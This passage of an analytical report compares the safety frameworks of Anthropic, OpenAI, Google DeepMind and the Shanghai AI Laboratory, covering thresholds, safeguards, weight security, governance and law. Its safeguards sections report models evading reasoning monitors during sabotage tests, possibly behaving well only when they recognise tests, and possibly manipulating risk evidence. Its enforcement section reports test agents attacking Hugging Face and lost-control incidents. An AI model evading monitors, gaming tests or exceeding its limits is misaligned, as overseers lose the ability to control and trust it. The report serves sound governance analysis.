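### How the lines are set

The laboratory calls its lines "preliminary boundaries". Since a yellow line is a scenario rather than a score, evaluators have to judge how much progress on a benchmark brings the scenario within reach. Two evaluators could place a model in different zones even if they agreed that it scored 41.7 on PACEbench.

The companies have not worked out how to set thresholds either. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, notes that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds and had said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

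Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, from July 2026, has more detailed red lines for cyber offense, biology, chemistry, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Tse and colleagues adopt both the lines and the zones, but want developers of open-weight models to act at a lower level of capability. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, or block abusive users as it could if it ran the model itself. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and share the result, so an ordinary criminal does not need the skill to do it. Developers therefore have to judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-equipped group could make from it. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be.

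They also add a fourth factor to E-T-C, societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A release crosses the threshold when the other three factors together create more danger than society can absorb. A model might become acceptable to release only once companies that make DNA check every order for dangerous sequences. This improves on a fixed capability level because the damage a model does depends partly on the defenses in place. The threshold is much harder to apply to weights that spread worldwide. A developer in a well-defended country would also have to consider the least prepared places the model could affect, and it has little control over how prepared they are.

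Tse and colleagues decide how much testing an open model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, and one well below them needs only light checks. This avoids burdening harmless releases, but an open model of fixed ability would need fewer checks each year as the closed models improved. OpenAI and Google avoid this problem in biology by using fixed baselines. Tse and colleagues recognize that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and ask developers to review the cumulative trend.

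### Overlap with the companies' thresholds

The yellow and red lines most closely resemble paired levels such as OpenAI's High and Critical or Google's Tracked and Critical. Google's alert thresholds also give early warning, but each marks a point on the way to a particular capability level and has no scenario of its own. The similarity is greatest in biology, where all of these frameworks cover models that help people make weapons. The Shanghai, OpenAI and Google frameworks also set thresholds for cyber offense, but Anthropic's does not.

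The Shanghai framework gives persuasion more weight than any of the three companies do. It sets a separate red line for persuasion, while only Google among the companies has a threshold for manipulation, and that threshold is exploratory. In July 2025 the laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, more clearly than in any other area. Taken literally, that would have required a controlled release for most of the leading chatbots then on the market, because of an ability that is hard to separate from explaining things well. A threshold that most models cross on the day it is introduced gives no early warning unless it can distinguish ordinary persuasiveness from manipulation.

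The frameworks also differ on self-replication. The laboratory assigns models a zone for it, whereas OpenAI only studies it and Anthropic reduced its original threshold to a checkpoint in 2024.

None of the three companies has a threshold for collusion, and the Shanghai framework is ahead of them mainly because the laboratory has tested for it. The laboratory assigned collusion no zone because it considers it a systemic risk, which cannot be assessed solely from the relationship between a model's capability and its risk. Ten agents might commit a fraud that none could manage alone, so testing each model separately would miss the danger. Tse and colleagues also do not list collusion among the areas with red lines in version 2.0.

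## Safeguards required once a threshold is reached

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives people with an undergraduate biology degree real help in making and releasing a known pathogen. The model would have crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI would rate its capability High. Google would place it at the Critical level if the expected harm was severe, and otherwise at the Tracked level. In the Shanghai risk framework, it would be in the yellow zone or worse.

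Under all of these frameworks, a company can still deploy a model that has reached a threshold if it adds safeguards, unless the model is in the Shanghai framework's red zone. Some safeguards stop people from misusing a model, some stop thieves from copying its weights, and some stop the model from doing harm on its own initiative.

### Protection against misuse

Anthropic would apply ASL-3, a set of protections it first used in May 2025 and plans to maintain or improve. The central protection is a layer of classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic trained the first ones, Constitutional Classifiers, using written rules about what to allow and block, and it now treats their robustness as a minimum. Classifiers can also obstruct legitimate work, such as vaccine research, so Anthropic exempts some trusted users and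 controls who gets an exemption. It keeps looking for new jailbreaks by red teaming, rewarding outsiders who report them, and gathering intelligence about attackers.

OpenAI has no standard package of this kind. For every plausible way in which a user could cause severe harm, it has to support at least one of three claims:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for instance because it refuses reliably or never learned the relevant facts. OpenAI can test this by measuring how much effort red teamers need to break through.
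- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, OpenAI will catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The evidence could include how fast staff respond to alerts and how soon they patch a known jailbreak.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who can use the model will not misuse it in this way. OpenAI can check identities and open the model to wider groups step by step.

One layer is rarely enough, as a hypothetical example shows. If a model refuses 99 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon, and monitoring stops nine in ten of the rest, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance falls sharply if OpenAI bans the account after a few attempts, but less so if the attacker can open new accounts without detection. OpenAI's list of possible tests includes measuring how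 many accounts an attacker can open this way. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but a jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, doubts that such layers of safeguards can handle High-level threats. He expects them mostly to delay attackers, especially if the model is well above the threshold and the public has access to it for a long time. This is plausible because an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed eventually. The delay is still useful if the developer uses it to fix the weaknesses that attackers find.

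Google would choose from measures such as safety training, account moderation, identity checks and jailbreak patching, then test whether they work. It would estimate the risk that remains with these safeguards in place and release the model only if an internal governance body found that risk acceptable. A small private release may need less protection than a public one, and more protection is needed if there is a history of attempted misuse. Google applies this process only to external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

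For a model in the yellow zone, the Shanghai AI Laboratory calls for strengthened safeguards and controlled deployment. The wording suggests a stricter rule than the companies have, since all three allow a general release if the safeguards are good enough.

### Before release or during development

OpenAI's two capability levels differ in when safeguards must be ready. A model with High capability needs misuse safeguards before OpenAI deploys it externally, but it needs security controls during development because thieves could steal its weights before release. A model with Critical capability needs the full set of safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because an employee could misuse it or it could do serious damage by itself.

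The timing matters if the pathogen model improves until it can help experts create a new and highly dangerous agent.

| Framework | Model helps novices make a known pathogen | Model helps experts create a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plan | ASL-3 protections | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats |
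| OpenAI | High-standard security, and misuse safeguards before external release | Safeguards during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google | Security level 2+ and, if the harm would be severe, a safety case before external release | The same, as there is no higher level |
| Shanghai | Strengthened safeguards and controlled deployment, if in the yellow zone | Suspension of development, deployment or both, if in the red zone |

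OpenAI's requirements change the most between the two columns, but in 2025 it had not specified any safeguards for the stricter Critical level. It expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Astra reached it in cybersecurity before an update appeared, and OpenAI worked out which safeguards the model needed during its development. Outsiders have much less to hold a company to under an if-then commitment when the company has not yet decided which safeguards a threshold will trigger.

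### Anthropic's plans and its industry recommendations

Since version 3.0, the RSP has listed two responses to each threshold. One is Anthropic's plan for itself, which it generally expects to achieve whatever its competitors do. The other is what it thinks every frontier developer should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

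For a model that helps with known weapons, the two responses are close. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, though it offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. The responses differ much more on the security of model weights at higher thresholds:

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan for weight security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 security | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
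| Novel chemical and biological weapons | At least ASL-3 security | Probably about SL4 |
| Automated research and development | "Moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security | Probably about SL4, plus protection against insiders, including the chief executive |

SL4 is the fourth of five security levels for model weights defined by RAND, an American research organization. Each level is based on the attackers it should stop. SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. SL4 should withstand the standard operations of the most capable hacking organizations, which are mostly state agencies. Only SL5 is meant to stop those organizations when a theft is their top priority.

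In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It reasoned that the danger with known weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, is more likely to cause this than a theft. This argument is sensible for known weapons but much weaker for novel ones, where a single well-funded team with a stolen copy might be enough. In its plan for the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic still promises only protections as strong as ASL-3.

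The recommended security level also depends on who joins a credible safety regime. Anthropic would calibrate security to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by such a regime, so developers and states that joined would not need to guard against theft by one another. If the countries with the best hackers all took part, a level below SL4 might be enough.

Anthropic believes that a model over either of the two higher thresholds probably needs SL4, but has not promised to provide it. Admitting this is more honest than calling a lower standard safe, but it does not make the weights more secure.

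### Weight security at Google and OpenAI

Google ties its thresholds to RAND's scale more directly. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach its Critical levels in weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The added measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, checks for tampering with training data, and red teaming that simulates advanced hackers. Google recommends level 3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 once a model can fully automate the work of Google's research teams.

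Google weighs the damage a theft could do against how much security would hinder innovation. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. This seems right for amateurs, but a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them, giving amateurs access. For cyberattacks, Google concedes that states might want the model but expects automated defenses and social adaptation to limit the harm.

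Google's security levels are only loosely binding. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its concrete measures, so there is no list that anyone could use to check whether "level 3" has been met. Google may also accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer relied on that exception, none would have to improve first. Google says the whole field must adopt level 4 together.

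OpenAI does not use RAND's levels. For models with High capability, it requires standard corporate practices such as multi-factor authentication, multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI also says in its legal framework that it encrypts unreleased weights and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. This shows what the company does more clearly than Google's levels do, but it does not show whether a state agency could get past these measures.

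### Protection against the model's own actions

The pathogen model might also act dangerously without a malicious user. OpenAI allows several arguments that this risk is low: the model cannot carry out the harm alone, it has good values, it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out, people and other AI systems would catch it, or it has no access to the tools it would need. To test the monitoring, red teamers can train a deliberately hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and see whether the monitors notice. OpenAI also suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model faces simpler and weaker versions of the real security controls. A model that can't get past these probably can't get past the real ones.

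At the High level, though, OpenAI requires these safeguards only for cybersecurity, and only when it deploys a model internally on a large scale, so the pathogen model would not need them. Mowshowitz finds this hard to justify, since OpenAI acknowledges that misalignment matters in several fields. The framework partly addresses this objection by allowing OpenAI to require a report on a model's misalignment safeguards, whichever field it is dangerous in, if the model can also carry out long tasks without human direction.

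OpenAI's practice now goes further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely in internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring system for its most capable training runs adds about 20 percent to the computing power they need.

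Google requires a risk assessment as soon as a model reaches the Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, and repeats it periodically. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. At the two Critical levels for AI research, Google must also make a safety case before external release and before high-risk internal use. Its biology rules alone would require none of this for the pathogen model, which leaves a gap similar to OpenAI's.

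Anthropic addresses the problem by publishing its reasoning. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behavior without Anthropic's knowledge. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies heavily on the misalignment being absent.

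To support that claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. Several moderately strong reasons can together make a very strong case, provided they would not all fail together. A model that recognized tests and behaved well in them could undermine more than one of these reasons, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

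The assessment includes a review by Claude, which might catch errors that people missed. But Anthropic warns in the RSP that once AI systems do much of the risk analysis, they might also manipulate the evidence. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence at the automated research threshold. Its own plan for that threshold includes an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behavior by staff or models.

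Monitoring also gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. A safeguard that was adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next.

### From lists of controls to safety cases

Anthropic used to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) by a list of required controls. It began to loosen the lists in October 2024, when it replaced detailed measures for ASL-3 with more general standards and requirements for meeting them. It still uses the ASL labels for protections it already has. For future models, it now considers a list "overly rigid" and instead specifies what a developer must be able to show. For known weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will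 not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the model or by stealing it.

A company can install every control on a list and still be unsafe, because the list may not cover the route an attacker uses. An argument that a system is safe has to address the actual danger, but people may reasonably disagree about whether the argument is strong, whereas anyone can check whether a company has installed a particular control.

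Other industries call such an argument a safety case. OpenAI describes it as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. It doubts that developers can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models grow, and it treats full safety cases for training runs as an aspiration. Google already requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a Critical level, but not for the Tracked levels. In the pathogen example, Google's judgment about whether the harm would be severe or only significant therefore also determines how much it has to prove.

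OpenAI currently requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its staff first list the plausible ways the harm could happen. They match each one to safeguards, choose how to measure how well each safeguard works, and set a level it has to reach. They record the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations. An internal advisory group then decides whether it is confident in the safeguards, needs more evidence, or wants stronger protection or a more limited release. OpenAI gives no overall figure for how much risk may remain, so a company that accepted a 1 percent chance of disaster could use the same wording as one that accepted only 0.01 percent.

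OpenAI used to rerun the dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but it has abandoned that method and calls it flawed. A model that refuses every question on a standard test might still answer when a determined attacker rephrases them, so testing each safeguard against people trying to defeat it is a clear improvement.

Other companies' releases can also reduce the safeguards a developer requires. When Google assesses residual risk, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, because its own release would then add little danger (a low marginal risk). OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards for the same reason, but it must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay better protected than the competitor.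 This reasoning is sound for any one release, but if every developer applied it, the least careful company's choices would affect how much protection the others provide. OpenAI's requirement to stay better protected than the competitor only partly prevents this.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals with dates for some of the company's plans on security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic has promised to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot achieve it. They are meant to get different parts of the company to cooperate on work that brings no immediate commercial benefit.

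Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company completed its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. In the RSP, Anthropic describes the goal as being better at finding potential jailbreaks than all participants in its reward programs combined. This is a good goal because it sets a standard that outsiders can understand.

Other goals are easier to meet. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals by launching its moonshot security projects and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching the projects does not in itself make the model weights more secure, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the continuing work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a newer goal, a policy framework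 on how fast AI development should go. This would bring Anthropic closer to the main concern of the AI-45° law, which is the speed of progress as well as the danger of particular models.

### Safety inside the model

The Shanghai researchers prefer building safety into a model, as the Causal Ladder proposes, to adding controls around it later. The laboratory's yellow-zone rules do not depend on this preference, since a developer could strengthen either kind of protection.

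The companies' approach differs in emphasis. All three train their models to behave safely, and OpenAI calls alignment its main way of preventing misaligned behavior, with monitoring as a second layer. Outside controls have practical advantages against misuse because a developer can update a filter without retraining the model, and a monitor can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations that the model may never process together. But these controls work only where the developer can apply them.

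### When the weights are public

Almost all of the safeguards above work only while the developer controls the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without classifiers, monitoring or identity checks, and guarding the weights becomes pointless. Only the effects of safety training remain, and further training can remove much of them.

Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights can make earlier safety reports out of date, in which case OpenAI has to assess the model again. Its testers should then retrain the model as an attacker would. If OpenAI wanted to publish the pathogen model's weights, it could not rely on monitoring or on trusting its users, so it would have to show that people could not get the dangerous help from the model even by retraining it. It might remove the relevant knowledge from the training data, which is probably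 harder to reverse than refusal training. But a model that really lacked that knowledge would probably no longer be over the threshold.

Google can waive its recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This exception applies only to security, so Google would still have to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before an external release. Most of the measures it lists for that purpose stop working once people run the model themselves.

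Anthropic says nothing specific about publishing weights. Its recommendations cover harm through a company's products and harm through stolen weights, but not harm through weights that a company releases itself. The omission matters little for Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, but it matters more in advice for the whole industry, because some companies publish their weights. A developer could follow the wording literally by protecting its weights from theft and still publish them, which is obviously not what Anthropic intends.

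The Shanghai rules imply a stricter answer on open-weight models, because a yellow-zone model needs controlled deployment and a developer cannot control how a model is deployed once anyone can download it. Concordia AI and Z.AI are also stricter with open models, setting lower thresholds for them. These rules may have come too late for some models. In July 2025, the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone in biology for most of the models it tested. The models tested included DeepSeek-R1, whose weights were already public.

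## Who judges compliance at the three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly rely on their own employees to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Suppose each company has added safeguards to the pathogen model from the earlier example and wants to release it. Outsiders may test the model or comment on the evidence, but none of the three frameworks lets an outside auditor stop the release.

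### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which describes the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues then check the report for weak reasoning and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic gives these two the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They ordinarily make their decision before sharing it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who choose some of the directors.

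The rule is stricter when Anthropic argues from marginal risk, for instance that the pathogen model adds little danger because competitors' models already give the same help. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also believes that the industry's models together pose a high risk, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it would do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

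An extra check makes sense here, because any company can point to a less careful rival. But whether that argument played a "major" role is a matter of judgment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests requiring the Board's approval for every model above a certain capability level. That would leave less room for interpretation.

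Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. If the pathogen model were significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic had already analyzed publicly, the company would publish a separate analysis when it released the model. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic allows itself 30 days after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company may already be using the model during that time.

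Anthropic publishes a redacted report, discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees see the full text. Before July 2026, everyone with regular clearance saw it, but Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

Anthropic's employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and its Board receives a summary of the reports every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director receives it. Anthropic also promises to protect employees who make reports from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns. Employee reporting may be one of the more effective checks because employees know the evidence better than most outsiders could, but it depends on people being willing to accuse their own employer.

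### When Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers

A full external review is obligatory only if a Risk Report meets two conditions:

- **Highly capable models:** the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its automated research threshold.
- **Significant redactions:** the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust can make this finding.

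The pathogen model's biological abilities would not require a review, however dangerous they were. Even a heavily redacted report on it would not need one as long as no model in the report was over the research threshold. A report on a model over that threshold could also avoid review if Anthropic published nearly everything. The second exemption is easier to defend because outsiders could check the reasoning themselves.

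Anthropic's summary of its plans for the automated research threshold also mentions external review but omits the condition about redactions. That condition probably still applies, because a footnote describes the summary as an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. This power matters more than the two conditions if the trustees are willing to use it, because they don't have to wait for Anthropic to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. But the Trust can ask for a private review, and then the public may never see the result.

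Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience with dangerous-capability tests and the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, the people doing the work and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those individuals must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also rules out organizations whose success depends entirely on work for it and similar companies. Reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. They can publish their criticisms as long as they reveal no confidential information.

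Reviewers cannot delay a release. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may already have acted on the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

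About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This audit could establish that a Risk Report came out on time and went to the right people, but it would not examine whether the report assessed the risk correctly.

Procedural checks do find problems. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own first year under the RSP found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one field to establish the required safety buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and relaxed two of the rules it had broken, extending the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the fixed buffer. Both changes may have been reasonable, but an independent auditor could not have changed the rules after finding a violation.

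### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's staff test a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group assesses whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

The group has little independence from the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without its participation. So if the group thought the pathogen model's safeguards were too weak, OpenAI could still release the model without breaking the framework's decision-making rules.

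The main check on OpenAI's leadership is the Board, which can reverse a decision or require a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. The Board's power is formally broader than the approval role Anthropic gives its own Board, because it does not depend on what kind of argument the company used. But the directors have to choose to use it, and leadership does not need their approval before a release.

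The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that leadership will get its way even if the advisory group, the committee or the Board objects. This is more persuasive for the advisory group, which leadership appoints, than for the Board, which has formal authority over leadership. Still, the Board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he was back within a week, which suggests that this authority is difficult to use, although that dispute was not about a decision under the framework.

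OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. In its first framework, it had promised that independent third parties would audit its test results, either by reproducing them or by reviewing the methods. The same commentary says OpenAI ignored that promise, and calls the current wording weaker but more honest.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is over a High threshold, OpenAI also promises to describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

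There is also some doubt about who does the testing. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have trouble settling the question because the framework assigns duties to the advisory group and to leadership but does not guarantee a testing team of any particular size or independence.

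### Google DeepMind's governance bodies

Google leaves decisions about remaining risk to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 version of its framework named three as examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It did not provide for independent members on any of them.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added a section on governance, which a GovAI researcher calls "thin" in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The section describes responsibilities spread across the organization and procedures for escalating problems, but it does not explain who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. Google may involve outside parties "as needed", but the section does not specify when or what they would see.

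Google may have careful internal procedures that it doesn't publish, so this does not show that its decisions are worse. But if Google released the pathogen model after an internal dispute, outsiders could not tell whether it had followed its own process, because it has published hardly any process to compare the decision with. If outsiders learned that OpenAI's chief executive had overruled the advisory group, they would at least know that the rules allowed it.

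### What the law adds

Three sets of rules now give the companies' promises some legal force. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
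| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
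| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |

Illinois has enacted a law on the same subjects of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires a company to keep only the promises in the framework it publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI identifies its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as that framework. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. Breaking a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's RSP therefore does not automatically violate SB 53, although a false public statement about catastrophic risk could.

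The separation makes some sense, because the voluntary policies cover things the law doesn't require, and a company might drop those commitments if it could be fined for breaking them. But the best-known promises, including Anthropic's rules on external review, may therefore not be enforceable. Google does not appear to have published a separate compliance document. If its Frontier Safety Framework is also its legal framework, Google's main policy has the most direct legal force of the three. However, Google also gives the vaguest account of its decisions, and a regulator could enforce little in a promise to consult outsiders "as needed".

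Another gap is that SB 53's duties for individual frontier models apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training such as reinforcement learning. Those duties would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power, even if SB 53 covered the company that built it. The EU's limit is ten times lower, so it leaves a smaller gap.

The EU code is also the strictest on outside testing. Under SB 53, a developer has to disclose how much it used third-party evaluators but doesn't have to use any. By signing the EU code, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. In its legal framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts.

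For the EU, OpenAI must consider every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It also assesses the whole framework at least once a year, and if it finds that it has failed to follow the code, it must write a plan to correct the failure. OpenAI is still the first to judge its own compliance, but a regulator can now disagree.

### How enforcement has worked so far

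SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and on the government to check what they say about those precautions, which has been the harder part. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that this approach is a way to gather evidence about a fast-moving technology before writing stricter rules.

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have violated SB 53 with its Astra releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. If the group is right, the law is working as intended, because it turns a broken promise into a possible offense. But a company that had never made the commitment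 could not have violated it, so the law also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

In the largest incident so far, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. SB 53 did not cover the attack, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

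In November, California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that predate SB 53. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. A court has yet to decide whether the accusations are true. If the state wins, companies may have to treat their public statements about safety as enforceable even where SB 53 does not apply.

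The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to verify a company's claims. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Unlike an outside reviewer working by invitation, a state with the power to demand documents can at least go to court over such answers.

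Stricter rules may follow. On 18 November, California released its next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Outside ratings

Independent groups also grade the companies, but their grades have no legal force. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compares companies' written frameworks with good practice in established risk management. It scores how well they identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how well they assign responsibility for managing them. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts grades companies on a wider range of evidence, including current harms, information sharing and plans for controlling very advanced AI.

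| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| xAI | 18% | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not rated | D |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D− |

SaferAI can rate only published frameworks, and the Chinese companies had none. The Index doesn't require a framework, but its grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as well as poor safety. The Chinese companies' grades are close to those of Meta and xAI, so the clearest gap in the Index is between the top three companies and everyone else, rather than between the United States and China.

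These grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP and Google's version 3.1. They are also a poor guide to compliance, since a company could earn a high score for an ambitious policy and then ignore it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests measure how models from both countries behave, but not whether the companies keep their promises.

### Marking their own work

Williams and Freund say Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The same objection applies at least as strongly to OpenAI and Google, whose frameworks never require an outside review.

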